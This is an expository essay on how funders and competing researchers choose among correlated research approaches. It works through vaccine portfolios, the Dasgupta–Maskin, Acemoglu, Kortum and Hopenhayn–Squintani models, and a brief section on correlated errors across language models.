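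For August 2020, they estimated a 90% chance of no general problem and an 80% chance of no problem in a subcategory. They gave platforms with a long record 80%, RNA 60% and DNA 40%. The last factor ranged from 14% for a vaccine not yet tested in people to 50% for one in phase 3, the final stage of trials. Multiplying the four factors gives a 29% chance of success for an inactivated-virus vaccine in phase 3 and 22% for an RNA vaccine at the same stage.

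If a country has already ordered four inactivated-virus vaccines from one subcategory, all in phase 3, the chance that at least one succeeds is 54% on these figures. A fifth vaccine of the same kind adds 1.8 percentage points, while an RNA vaccine in phase 3 adds 8.6. Even a DNA vaccine not yet tested in people, with a 4% chance of success, adds 1.6 points, nearly as much as the fifth inactivated-virus one.

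A real government would value the fifth vaccine more than this, because every success adds doses per month. Ahuja and colleagues therefore counted the total capacity of all the successful vaccines. They concluded that a large, diversified portfolio was valuable, since in their model no single vaccine had a better than even chance of succeeding in the summer of 2020. Their probabilities are informed guesses based on discussions with experts and the records of earlier vaccines, and a funder of a new field has no such records.

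### When only one approach can be right

Dasgupta and Maskin mention the opposite case in a footnote. In basic research, sometimes only one approach to a problem is right, and nobody knows in advance which. The approaches are then negatively correlated, because if one is right the others must be wrong.

Suppose exactly one of ten approaches is right, each is equally likely to be the right one, and the right one always works. Each still has a 10% chance of working, and the correlation between any two is −0.11, the same size as in the family but with the opposite sign.

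| Approaches funded | All in one family (s = 0.5) | Independent | Exactly one of ten is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 18% | 19% | 20% |
| 5 | 34% | 41% | 50% |
| 10 | 45% | 65% | 100% |

In the last column, every approach adds ten points. The returns don't diminish, so if the first approach is worth its cost, the tenth is too. Loch and colleagues make the same assumption in their model of testing.

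A portfolio can have both kinds of correlation. Suppose two families of approaches rest on rival assumptions, exactly one of which is true, such as two incompatible theories of what causes a disease. Approaches within a family then tend to fail together, but one family can succeed only when the other can't. With five approaches in each family, s = 0.5 and r = 0.2, the chance of success is 67%, compared with 56% for two families with unrelated assumptions. It is also slightly higher than for ten independent approaches. If ten approaches all share one assumption, an outsider that rests on the rival assumption needs only about a 1.1% chance of success to add more than an eleventh insider would.

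All of this assumes that one of the approaches is right. If there is only a 60% chance that any of the ten is right, funding all ten gives a 60% chance of funding the right one, and the belief that the list is complete is itself a shared assumption.

### Why correlation is hard to measure

A funder usually has to guess these correlations before anything has worked, and failures alone are weak evidence about them. In the first example, the chance that all ten approaches fail is 35% if they are independent and 55% if they form one family. If a funder thought the two cases equally likely and then saw all ten fail, the funder should raise the probability that they were a family only to 61%. Several successes would be better evidence, but by then the funder would no longer need to choose.

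The alternative is to ask experts to estimate the correlations. Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers, in a 2021 white paper on the funding of risky science, warn that correlation between research paths is hard to determine, especially when the paths have very different goals and methods. There are also many correlations to judge, since a hundred proposals make 4,950 pairs. Most panels instead score proposals one at a time. Buzzacchi points out that this would be correct if the proposals were independent, so such a panel in effect assumes every correlation is zero.

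He also lists likely sources of correlation. Projects that use the same methods tend to succeed or fail together. Members of one scientific community draw on the same knowledge and often use the same facilities, such as the CERN particle physics laboratory. Risks specific to one team, such as its members' skills or health, make outcomes less correlated. A panel confined to one subdiscipline will therefore tend to hold a riskier portfolio than it realises. Adding reviewers may not help much. Franzoni and colleagues note that people with the same background knowledge or beliefs can make the same errors, and reviewers who were all trained to accept an assumption are unlikely to ask what happens if it is false.

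Language models give some idea of how strong such effects can be, because researchers can ask many models the same questions and count the shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) did this for more than 350 models. Among 71 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had guessed at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even after accounting for company and architecture.

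Some of this agreement can arise without a common origin, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others. But one pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were directly related. A funder who counted them as independent because they came from different companies would have been badly wrong.

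In one simulation, firms used language models to screen job applicants, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms chose independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview from any of them. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Shared error may not explain the whole gap, because the models may partly be agreeing about who is a weak candidate.

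The correlation is easier to establish than its causes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The suggested explanations are overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture, but the comparison can't show how much each contributes. Some of the correlation also comes from the measure itself. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who both answer 50% have identical errors whatever happens, even if they have nothing else in common.

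The way researchers run a test can create correlation too. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that one model tends to get right or wrong together, perhaps because they all require a fact it lacks. He found such groups when all the questions in a run shared a random seed (the number that starts the random draws) or the same worked examples in the prompt, but not when he drew each answer independently. Similarly, a benchmark or dataset shared across a research field could make approaches look more alike than they are or hide a flaw in all of them.

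Naming the shared assumptions is more practical than estimating thousands of correlations. The vaccine model needed only one probability for the virus, one for each platform, one for subcategories and one for each stage of trials, and the correlations followed from those. A funder can do the same on a smaller scale by asking what would have to be true for each approach to work and noting which answers recur. Acting on the result may be unpopular, because a panel that balances its portfolio may have to reject a proposal that scored better than one it funds. Franzoni and colleagues raise the question of whether this is fair.

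## Do rival researchers choose projects that are too alike?

A funder whose approaches all share a weakness can pay for one that doesn't. When researchers choose their own projects, someone has to take on the unusual one and accept its higher cost or lower odds of success, although much of the benefit goes to others. Dasgupta and Maskin built their 1987 model to find out whether competing researchers do this as often as would be best for society, and tentatively concluded that they don't.

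### Two research units on a line

In the model, two research units work on the same problem. Each picks a project from a line that runs from 0 to 1. They choose at the same time, knowing each other's costs and possible rewards. The closer the two projects are, the more correlated their results. Conventional projects are in the middle, and costs rise with distance from it. Society uses only the better of the two results. The unit that produced it wins a prize equal to that result's full value to society, and the other unit gets nothing.

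Markets can misdirect research for many reasons, and Dasgupta and Maskin assume most of them away. In their model, the number of research units is fixed at two, and the units can't shirk and don't mind risk. The remaining mismatch is that society wants the problem solved no matter who solves it, while each unit wants to be the one that does.

They also give a simpler version, in which a project either succeeds or fails, all projects cost the same, and unusual ones are less likely to work. For illustration, let a project at position a on the line have a chance of success of

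p(a) = 0.3 − 0.4·(a − ½)²,

which is 30% in the middle and 20% at either end. The correlation between the two projects is 1 minus the distance d between them. A unit that succeeds alone earns 2. If both succeed, each earns 1, which is also what each would earn on average in a race for a prize of 2 that either was equally likely to win.

When the units are equally far from the middle, each succeeds with probability p = 0.3 − 0.1·d², and the probability that at least one succeeds is p + d·p·(1−p). Moving the units apart lowers the first term and raises the second. The planner chooses the distance that maximizes the sum. The rivals reach an equilibrium in which neither gains by moving alone.

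| Where the two units work | Correlation | Each unit's chance | At least one succeeds | Both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the middle | 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Equilibrium (0.34 and 0.66) | 0.67 | 28.9% | 35.7% | 22.2% |
| Planner's choice (0.15 and 0.85) | 0.30 | 25.1% | 38.3% | 12.0% |
| Opposite ends (0 and 1) | 0 | 20.0% | 36.0% | 4.0% |

The rivals do choose projects that are too alike, but the loss is modest. They solve the problem 35.7% of the time, compared with 38.3% for the pair of projects a planner would choose. The planner's pair is 8.3 percentage points better than having both rivals work in the middle, and the rivals gain 5.7 of those points without any planning. Sending them to opposite ends would be barely better than letting them choose, because their projects would then have poor odds.

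### Why the rivals stop too soon

Suppose both units are at the equilibrium and one of them moves outwards by 0.01. Its chance of success falls by about 0.13 percentage points because its project is now a little worse. Its chance of succeeding alone rises by 0.13 points because the two projects now have less in common, so the chance that both succeed falls by 0.26 points. A sole success is worth 2 to the unit and a joint one is worth 1, so the gain and loss cancel and the unit has no reason to move.

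Society does gain from the move. The rival's own chance of success hasn't changed, so the chance that at least one succeeds has risen by the full 0.13 points. The rival gains too, because it is now more likely to be the only one to succeed and collect the whole prize. Economists call this an externality, an effect of one researcher's choice on others that the researcher is not rewarded or charged for. If the unit moved all the way to the planner's position and its rival did not move, the unit's average earnings would fall from 0.357 to 0.334, and the rival's would rise from 0.357 to 0.410.

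The same mismatch arises when results differ in quality. If one unit's result is worth 6 and the other's is worth 5, the winner collects 6 but adds only 1, because society would have had 5 without it. Dasgupta and Maskin quote the biologist Peter Medawar, who thought that if Watson and Crick had not found the structure of DNA, someone else, almost certainly Linus Pauling, would have found it very soon. On that view, Watson and Crick got credit for the whole discovery, although they only made it happen a little earlier.

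The model's equations imply that a prize equal to the difference between the best and second-best results would remove the distortion. In the success-or-failure version, this means paying a unit only if it alone succeeds. Each unit would then earn, on average, exactly what it adds to the chance of solving the problem, and the rivals would choose the planner's positions. Such a scheme would be hard to run, because the funder would have to know how good the losing result was, and if two units both succeeded, neither would be paid. It would also discourage independent confirmation of results, whose value Dasgupta and Maskin leave out of their model.

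### How far the result reaches

Dasgupta and Maskin prove excessive similarity under two sets of conditions. In the success-or-failure version, every project must have at most an even chance of success, and that chance must peak in the middle and fall more and more steeply on either side. With these conditions, they don't need to assume that the winner captures the full social value or that the units don't mind risk. Risk aversion makes the crowding worse. If a unit's satisfaction grows with the square root of its earnings, a sole success is only about 1.4 times as attractive as a joint one. In the example, the correlation then rises to 0.82 and the chance of success falls to 33.4%.

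For results that vary in quality, they assume that an unusually good pair of results is as likely as an equally bad one. The proof therefore doesn't cover the skewed returns that Scherer and Harhoff found.

The results are also local. Dasgupta and Maskin compare the conditions that the planner's choice and the equilibrium must each satisfy, and show that moving the projects slightly further apart would help. To locate the best pair, they have to assume that costs rise steeply enough with distance from the middle. They tell readers who find that assumption too restrictive that the distortions are still useful for guiding reform but may not show what the ideal portfolio looks like.

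### When moving apart is free

Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986) had studied much the same game a year earlier in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*. Two or more firms choose once, at the same time, how risky or how correlated their research will be, and the winner takes everything. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee found that "neither society nor firms have any preference for correlation per se", which sounds like the opposite of Dasgupta and Maskin's conclusion.

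The difference comes mainly from what a unit gives up by moving away from its rival. If it gives up nothing, less correlation is good for everybody, because society is more likely to get at least one success and each unit is more likely to be the only one to succeed. Dasgupta and Maskin, citing Bhattacharya and Mookherjee, write that both the rivals and the planner choose opposite ends of the line when moving apart has no offsetting disadvantage. So the quoted sentence probably means that nobody wants correlation for its own sake, rather than that nobody minds it.

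Dasgupta and Maskin then assume that more unusual projects are less likely to succeed, and the two sides disagree about how large a drop in the chance of success is worth accepting. The drop has to be large enough to matter. In the example, the most unusual projects have a 20% chance of success and the most ordinary have a 30% chance. The table shows what happens when the 20% changes and the rest of the curve is adjusted to fit.

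| Chance of the most unusual projects | What the planner wants | What the rivals choose |
|---|---|---|
| Above about 27% | Opposite ends | Opposite ends |
| Between 24% and about 27% | Opposite ends | Closer together |
| Below 24% | Some distance apart | Closer together than that |

With these prizes, the loss is at most about 3.3 percentage points, however steep the curve. It is largest when the planner would still choose unusual projects but the rivals find them slightly too unattractive.

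The two models may differ in other ways too. *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* (1984), the working paper that preceded the article, models firms that mix different "knowledge bases", which they may own privately or share with everyone. The mix determines how risky a firm's research is and how closely it resembles its rival's. A firm that changes its mix to become less like its rival may therefore also change its risk, and Bhattacharya and Mookherjee attribute the gap between private and social choices to risk.

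The better assumption depends on the field. Two chemists lose little by starting from different compounds if the compounds are equally promising. But a researcher who leaves a field's usual method may lose access to its tools, trained students and sympathetic reviewers. Part of that disadvantage exists only because everyone else uses the usual method.

### Too much spending and too much risk

Dasgupta and Maskin also ask whether rivals spend too much and take too many risks. For that question they assume that the two units' results are independent, so similarity does not affect the analysis.

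They find that rivals spend too much when a costlier project gives better results across the board. Suppose a result is worth 100 both to society and to the unit that wins the prize, the rival has an even chance of success, and two successful units are equally likely to win. One unit can raise its own chance of success by ten percentage points. The rival would have succeeded anyway half of the time, so the improvement is worth 5 to society. It is worth 7.5 to the unit, because the unit sometimes wins a prize the rival would have won. If the improvement costs 6, the unit will pay for it even though it costs more than it is worth to society.

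Whitmeyer (2026), in *Distributional Competition*, reaches a similar conclusion with far fewer restrictions on what firms can do. Each firm can choose any probability distribution for the date of its breakthrough, rather than a project from a fixed list, provided it pays the cost. The first to succeed gets a prize that shrinks with delay. In a symmetric equilibrium, each firm is at least as likely to have succeeded by any given date as the planner would like, so discoveries come inefficiently early. Whitmeyer's firms, like Dasgupta and Maskin's units in this part of their paper, succeed or fail independently.

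Both results depend on the winner capturing the whole value of the discovery, which Dasgupta and Maskin acknowledge is not generally true. If the discovery in the illustration were worth 200 to society and the prize stayed at 100, the improvement would be worth 10 to society but only 7.5 to the unit, which would spend too little. The crowding result depends less on this assumption. In the success-or-failure version, the size of the prize doesn't matter, only how much more a sole success pays than a joint one. When unusual projects cost more money, a smaller prize gives the units even less reason to choose them.

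Dasgupta and Maskin give an example of why rivals might take too much risk. One research unit's result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5. Its competitor can choose the same range or a wider one, from 3 to 6, with the same average. If both choose the narrow range, the better result is worth 4.67 on average, and each unit earns half of that, 2.33. If the competitor chooses the wide range, the better result is worth 4.89 on average, and the competitor earns 2.61 while its rival earns 2.28. The riskier project is therefore worth 0.22 more to society but 0.28 more to the competitor, which would pay up to 0.28 extra for it.

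This holds only if very good results are not too much rarer than moderately good ones. (If f(x) is the density of results at quality x, then x·f(x) must keep rising with x.) Evenly spread results meet the condition. The lognormal payoffs that Scherer used for his dartboard fail it for every result above the median, so we can't tell from the model whether rivals take too much risk in fields where a few results are worth far more than the rest.

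Other economists disagree about risk for similar reasons. *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* finds that when a fixed share of entrants win, an entrant should prefer riskier performance if that share is below half. That explains why rivals take risks but doesn't show that they take too many. In *Is the market biased against risky R&D?*, de Meza and Klette (1986) find that if invention times are symmetrically distributed, a patent race is never safer than society would like and may be riskier. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee find that the gap between the market's choice and society's depends on how skewed the discovery dates are and how much the firms dislike risk. Cabral (2019), in *Bias in Market R&D Portfolios*, gives a condition under which the market is biased against risky projects.

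Dasgupta and Maskin don't claim to know whether competition leads to too much research spending overall. In their model, rivals race too hard but spend too little on making their projects different.

### What multiple discoveries can prove

Scientists working independently often make the same discovery at about the same time. The sociologist Robert Merton called these discoveries "multiples". Dasgupta and Maskin think they are easy to explain, because much of the knowledge researchers build on is public, and so are many of the possible approaches. They cite an estimate from a history of the transistor that by the end of 1947 perhaps 25 organisations could have made one just from knowing it was possible.

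Multiples alone are not evidence that researchers are too alike, because any parallel strategy produces some, including a sensible planner's. In the example, both units succeed in 31% of the cases in which the planner's pair solves the problem, and in 62% of the cases in which the rivals do. An observer who saw only the 62% could not conclude that anything was wrong. If the most unusual projects had no chance of success, the planner would keep the units close together, and 65% of the solved problems would be multiples. To recognise an excess, one has to know how good the neglected projects were. Dasgupta and Maskin say the right question is whether there are too many multiples on average, and they tentatively answer yes. In their closing lines, however, they say that academics "work on projects which are far too similar!" Their model implies that rivals' projects are too similar, but it doesn't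 show by how much.

Counts of multiples also leave out failed efforts. In the equilibrium of the example, both units fail 64% of the time, often for the same reason, and historians rarely record such failures. Dasgupta and Maskin note that the counts therefore understate how much effort researchers duplicate. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) describes one cause of this duplication. A firm that reaches a dead end gains if its competitors keep working in the wrong direction, so it doesn't tell them, and they spend time and money on research it already knows is fruitless. This waste differs from the waste on the line, where each unit makes a single choice and learns nothing from the other.

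### From patents to scientific credit

A patent is close to a winner-take-all prize. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that science works the same way because scientists care intensely about being first. They think scientists care so much because nobody can usually tell afterwards how far behind the losers were. Scientific American also describes the priority rule as winner-take-all, and reports that some people think it gives society the best return on its investment because it rewards those who benefit society most. The model shows that this argument is flawed, since the winner may have done the most useful work and still have added very little to what the runner-up would have supplied.

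Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, do leave a record of the losers, because a team that loses a race has often already deposited its results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the archive to find races and compare the winners with the losers. The losing papers received 21% fewer citations. Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* reports that the study covered more than 1,600 races between 1999 and 2017, and that losing papers were almost 20% less likely to reach a top-ten journal. But in a 2023 draft Hill and Stein reported that losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all, and they concluded that these races are not winner-take-all.

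In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, this can make the crowding worse. A unit moves away from its rival to increase its chance of succeeding alone, and it has less reason to do so if joint success is nearly as rewarding. With the same numbers as before, the outcome depends on what each unit gets when both succeed.

| Each unit's reward when both succeed, as a share of a sole winner's | Correlation the rivals choose | Chance that at least one succeeds |
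|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 38.3% |
| 25% | 0.48 | 37.6% |
| 50% | 0.67 | 35.7% |
| 75% | 0.85 | 32.9% |
| 90% | 0.94 | 31.1% |

The top row matches the planner's choice, and the 50% row is the original example. A strict winner-take-all race also belongs in the 50% row. If both units succeed, each has an even chance of getting the whole prize, which is worth the same as a guaranteed half to a unit that doesn't mind risk. Only the total reward when both succeed matters. Dasgupta and Maskin's own condition covers only the top three rows, where a sole winner gets at least twice as much as a joint one, but with these numbers the last two rows are also equilibria.

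Hill and Stein's citation figures fit two different rows, depending on how a second paper affects the first. If the two papers divide the citations that one would have received alone, the winner gets about 56% and the loser 44%. The average is then half, and the loss from competition is modest. If the first paper loses nothing and the second gets 79% as many citations, the average is about 90%, and competition loses most of the gain from trying different projects. Comparing winners with losers can't show which case is right, because it doesn't reveal how many citations the winner would have had without a rival.

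But more generous credit for second place also gives teams less reason to rush, because they gain less by arriving first. A field that rewards runners-up well may therefore have less racing but more teams crowding into the same projects.

Citations are also only part of a scientist's reward, and structural biology is an unusual case. Teams racing to solve the same protein have already chosen the same target, so the data show what happens to the loser of a race but give little evidence about how either team came to enter it. Researchers might also crowd together without a race. In Mandler's (2011) model, scientists choose the project with the highest expected value and still favour slight variations on existing work over new lines that would eventually produce more. Rewarding them by citations instead can correct this but won't necessarily do so.

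## Why might a field neglect approaches that pay off later?

Researchers may also neglect an approach because nobody can use its results yet. Until the 2000s, almost all vehicle research was on petrol vehicles, although many people expected a large market for alternatives once oil became more expensive. Acemoglu (2012), in *Diversity and Technological Progress*, offers an explanation that doesn't require two teams to race for the same result.

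An inventor who improves a petrol car can sell it at once, but one who improves an electric car has to wait until buyers switch, and by then someone else has probably made a better one. The first inventor then earns nothing, because a patent gives its owner no royalties from a new product that goes far enough beyond the old one. Society still benefits, since the later inventor started from a better electric car. The petrol inventor also loses money when overtaken, but has made some sales by then. So the inventor in Acemoglu's model earns less than the invention adds, with a larger shortfall for technologies not yet in use, whereas the winner in Dasgupta and Maskin's model can earn more than the discovery added.

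### One scientist and two technologies

Acemoglu starts with a scientist who has one unit of time and spends x of it on the technology in use and 1 − x on an alternative. Spending time t on either gives a chance h(t) of improving that technology, with diminishing returns. An improvement raises its quality from 1 to 1 + λ.

There are two periods. In the first, only the technology in use can earn anything. In the second, the alternative replaces it with probability p, which here means the chance of a switch and not of success. Before anything goes on sale in the second period, someone else improves on the scientist's invention with probability v, and the scientist earns nothing more from it. The scientist's average return is

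(1+λ) · { h(x)·[1 + (1−p)(1−v)] + h(1−x)·p(1−v) }.

A planner also counts the value of the product after somebody else has improved it, so the planner's total is

(1+λ) · { h(x)·[1 + (1−p)(1−v) + (1−p)v(1+λ)] + h(1−x)·[p(1−v) + pv(1+λ)] }.

The scientist and the planner would each divide the time so that the last hour is worth the same on either technology. For illustration, suppose the chance of success is proportional to the square root of the time spent, with a 50% chance of a switch, a 50% chance that someone overtakes the invention and a quality step of 20%. For the scientist, a success is worth 1.25 on the technology in use and 0.25 on the alternative, leaving out a factor of 1.2 common to both. The ratio of time spent on the alternative to time spent on the technology in use is the square of the ratio of their values, (0.25/1.25)² = 0.04, so the scientist gives the alternative about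 4% of the time. The planner's values are 1.55 and 0.55, so the planner gives it about 11%.

The table keeps the other numbers fixed and varies the chance that someone overtakes the invention. Its last column compares the planner's total under the two ways of dividing the time.

| Chance that someone overtakes the invention | Scientist's time on the alternative | Planner's choice | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
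| 0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| 25% | 6.9% | 10.6% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 3.8% | 11.2% | 1.0% |
| 75% | 1.2% | 11.8% | 2.9% |
| 100% | 0% | 12.3% | 6.4% |

If nobody ever overtakes the invention, the scientist and the planner agree. As overtaking becomes more likely, the scientist gives up on the alternative, while the planner wants slightly more work on it because later inventors will build on its results. Whenever overtaking is possible, the scientist spends too little time on the alternative, but with these numbers this loses little value. The loss grows as the switch becomes more likely. If the switch were certain and the chance of being overtaken stayed at 50%, the scientist would spend 20% of the time on the alternative, the planner would spend 55%, and about 7% of the value would be lost.

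### How often technologies have to change

Acemoglu's full model has many products and many scientists, and time is continuous. Each product has a version in use and a successor that nobody can sell yet. At random times, at an average rate α, the successor replaces the version in use. Each scientist chooses whether to work on versions in use or on successors. If everyone works on versions in use, each one improves at an average rate η. Successors are ζ times as easy to improve, where ζ is at least 1. Some progress on the version in use carries over to its successor, whose quality never falls below a fraction γ of that version's. Acemoglu assumes that ζ·γ is at most 1, so successors are not easy enough to improve to outweigh their lower quality.

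He finds an equilibrium in which nobody works on successors at all. In that equilibrium, a scientist who tried one would earn

ζγ · α/(r + α + η)

times as much as the others, where r is the interest rate, and this is always less than 1. If switches were as frequent as improvements, the scientist would earn at most half as much.

Every switch then sets the product back to a fraction γ of its former quality. The more often switches happen, the more this costs, and Acemoglu shows that moving a few scientists to successors raises long-run growth when

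α > η/(ζγ).

If people value early output more than late output, the threshold is higher, at (r + η)/(ζγ).

This condition is hard to meet. Since ζγ is at most 1, a product has to change its technology more often than the technology in use gains one step of quality. Suppose the technology in use improves by one 20% step every two years on average, and its successor is four steps behind, with 48% of the quality, but 1.5 times as easy to improve. Products would then have to change technology at least every 17 months or so. Petrol cars improved many times before electric cars began to replace them. Read literally, the condition therefore fails for Acemoglu's own example, and moving a few scientists to electric cars would have slowed long-run growth.

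The two-period example always favours more work on the alternative because it assumes diminishing returns to research. A scientist who has spent almost no time on a technology gains a great deal from the first hour. In the full model, an hour of research is equally productive however many scientists already work on the same technology, so neglect alone does not make an approach worth trying.

The result also depends on new products replacing old ones. Acemoglu notes that if inventions were instead sold alongside existing products, nobody would be overtaken and the externality would disappear. He also cautions that cases where more varied research would have paid off don't show that it was a good bet at the time. He adds in a footnote that, with other mechanisms at work, a market could produce too much diversity.

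In principle, a patent system that made every later inventor in a line of research pay the earlier ones would solve the problem. Acemoglu thinks this is impractical, since every laser company would owe royalties to Heisenberg, Einstein and Bohr.

### Scientists who are out of step

His preferred remedy is researchers who differ from one another. Some may be better suited to the neglected technology, some may expect the switch sooner, and some may enjoy working on what others ignore.

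The two-period example shows how this can help. With the original numbers, a scientist who thought the switch had a 79% chance, when the true figure was 50%, would divide the time exactly as the planner would. One who thought the chance was 90% would give the alternative too much time, 16%, but would lose only 0.2% of the value. A scientist who judges the odds correctly and cares only about earnings loses 1.0%.

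In the full model, Acemoglu lets scientists differ in how easily they can improve successors, without changing the average. Everyone still works on versions in use if the scientists are similar, but if they differ enough, those with the most talent for successors switch to them. He proves that this raises growth if the differences are only slightly larger than the minimum needed to make anyone switch. Very large differences could lead almost half of all scientists to work on successors, which may be too many.

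Differences in talent do not fully restore the best allocation. Suppose switches are as frequent as improvements, successors have 48% of the quality of versions in use, and there is no interest. The equations then imply that scientists move to successors only if they are at least 4.1 times as productive on them as on versions in use, though growth would rise if anyone more than 2.1 times as productive moved. If switches were a tenth as common, the thresholds would be 22.8 and 20.7, and few scientists would be making the wrong choice. Acemoglu calls the diversity of researchers a "partial (imperfect) remedy".

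Differences in belief are a less reliable remedy than differences in talent. Scientists who are unusually good at improving successor technologies switch to them only when the switch is so productive that society gains too. Optimists are no better at improving successors than anyone else, so their switching raises growth only if technologies change often enough to meet the condition above.

A profit-seeking company would tell its optimists to work on versions of a technology already in use, although society may be better off if they ignore the instruction. Acemoglu suggests that this may justify universities and independent laboratories, where researchers can follow their own interests. The argument is stronger if those researchers disagree with one another. A university department whose members all trained in one tradition and hope to publish in the same journals may be as uniform as a company.

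### Kortum's reply

The economist Samuel Kortum commented on the chapter in the same volume (Kortum 2012, *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"*). He starts by asking why we don't have better electric cars by now. He accepts Acemoglu's basic argument, then builds a simpler model that reverses part of the conclusion.

His model keeps the technology in use and the alternative, which is ζ times as easy to improve, with ζ greater than 1. He admits that this assumption is ad hoc. His reason for it is that a technology nobody has worked on has more untapped opportunities. Unlike Acemoglu, he doesn't assume that the alternative's lower quality cancels out this advantage. An inventor's profit is also the same however advanced the product already is. Both kinds of research can then be worthwhile, and in equilibrium the share of research that goes to the alternative is

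[(ζ−1)·α − r] / (ζ·η),

as long as this is between 0 and 1. For illustration, suppose the alternative is twice as easy to improve, a switch comes every five years on average, discoveries arrive at a rate of one a year and the interest rate is 5%. The market then puts 7.5% of research into the alternative. The planner would put in all of it.

The market divides its research because crowding reduces profits. As more people work on the alternative, inventors there overtake one another sooner, and each invention earns less. This doesn't matter to the planner, because later work still builds on an invention that has been overtaken. The planner should work on whichever technology comes next, because improvements there are easier to find and will be ready when the switch happens. This holds whenever (ζ−1)·α is greater than r, which is also the condition for the market to put any research into the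 alternative. Otherwise, neither the market nor the planner works on it.

So the planner's choice is the less diverse one. Kortum points out that the results on diversity are the reverse of Acemoglu's "unless we redefine diversity to mean innovating on an alternative technology". In both models, the market does too little research on technologies that are not yet in use, but variety has no value in itself. Research on the successor prepares for a technology switch that is certain to come sooner or later. In the earlier sections, variety was valuable to the funder because a second approach might work if the first failed.

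Kortum's planner puts all the research into one approach because ζ is constant. If the easy improvements ran out as more people worked on the alternative, which seems likely, the planner would at some point divide the research too.

Acemoglu's model implies that extra research on a technology discourages others from joining, because each invention has less time to earn money. Kortum calls the logic impeccable but doubts that this effect holds back much real research. He suspects instead that intensive work on an alternative attracts more researchers, at least up to a point. For example, a good electric car needs a good battery, and progress on batteries needs a large, talented group of people who learn from one another and keep earning enough to continue. In his view, the problem is "not too much competition but lack of a critical mass". He presents this as speculation that still needs to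 be modeled.

Acemoglu's model contains a weaker version of the same effect. More research on successors raises their quality, which makes further research on them more profitable, so there could be a second equilibrium in which some people work on them. He finds that the effect is usually too weak to matter, and he rules out the second equilibrium when, for example, each improvement raises quality by 20% and successors are no more than 20% easier to improve.

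The two explanations call for different remedies. If inventors avoid an approach because others will overtake them, a few people with unusual tastes can do useful work on it alone. If the approach needs a critical mass of researchers, those few may achieve little, and a funder would have to recruit a whole group at about the same time.

### Too many people on the best problems

The theories so far concern rival ways to do one job. Researchers also choose among separate problems, and they may choose badly even if every result is immediately useful and its discoverer keeps the full value. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) study this case in *On the Direction of Innovation*. They call a problem "hot" if it has a high expected return for each researcher, whether because the result is valuable or because the problem is easy.

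In their example, two researchers face two problems, worth 3 and 1. One researcher working on a problem has a 3/8 chance of solving it, and two working on the same problem have a 1/2 chance between them. Over a single period, putting both on the better problem has an expected value of 1.5, the same as putting one on each. If they can try whatever remains unsolved in a second period, starting with both on the better problem is worth 2.50 and starting with one on each is worth about 2.55. But a researcher who starts alone on the lesser problem earns about 0.90 instead of 1.25, so both start on the better one. The other researcher would gain about 0.40 if the first made that move, from having the better problem to themselves.

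Part of the loss is the same as in Dasgupta and Maskin's model, since an extra researcher on a popular problem takes some of the others' chances of winning. Hopenhayn and Squintani add two further causes:

- When someone solves a problem, everyone else who was working on it has to pay the cost of moving to a new one. The more people a problem attracts, the greater this waste.
- A good problem that stays unsolved is still there next year. The planner counts this as a reason not to rush. For competing researchers it hardly matters, because by next year a crowd will have made that problem no more profitable than any other.

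Researchers in the market solve the best problems too soon, so the problems left for later are less valuable. In the version of the model where new problems keep arriving, researchers crowd into the better ones until the total value of research is no higher than if everyone had worked on the least valuable problem that anyone attempts.

Hopenhayn and Squintani's estimates of the loss vary widely. If researchers can't move to a new problem, the planner's total is at most about 20% higher than the market's, for the family of value distributions the paper examines. If researchers can move, and the values of problems follow a distribution based on earlier estimates of patent values, the market achieves only about 28% of the planner's total when a move costs 1 million, and about 17% as that cost falls towards zero. Yet the market is efficient if moving is entirely free. The jump occurs because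 larger crowds gather on the best problems as the cost of moving falls, and the model puts no limit on their size. Hopenhayn and Squintani describe these figures as back-of-the-envelope, and the figures are better evidence that the loss could be large than of its exact size.

In Acemoglu's model, inventors neglect work that pays off later because they can't capture its future value. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, researchers neglect less profitable problems even though they capture the full value of their solutions. Better patents would not fix this, since a patent gives rights over a solution and these researchers lack rights over the problem. Hopenhayn and Squintani favour subsidies for less profitable work, such as developing drugs for rare diseases. They also warn that prizes and academic careers may draw even more people to a few high-profile breakthroughs.

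They assume that new problems arrive at a fixed rate, no matter which problems researchers solve. If solving a good problem tends to reveal other good ones, society has more reason to hurry, and they acknowledge that this would reduce part of the loss.

### Quick results and valuable ones

In *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017), companies race towards easy but less valuable discoveries, but they also take on difficult inventions when they can keep a larger share of the value. The market can therefore be too cautious or too radical, whereas in Acemoglu's model it always favours the technology in use.

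The planner in Bryan and Lemus's model doesn't diversify research either. According to Hopenhayn and Squintani, researchers in the model can switch projects for free and never duplicate one another's work, so it is best to put everyone on the most valuable project and then move on to the next.

Bryan and Lemus conclude that a policy can correct the direction of research only if it accounts for inventions that companies could have made but didn't. Patents and prizes reward only inventions that exist. In another version of the abstract, reprinted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), they write that such policies may do worse than leaving the market alone. The policy they call for would be hard to run, because a funder would have to judge projects that nobody has tried.

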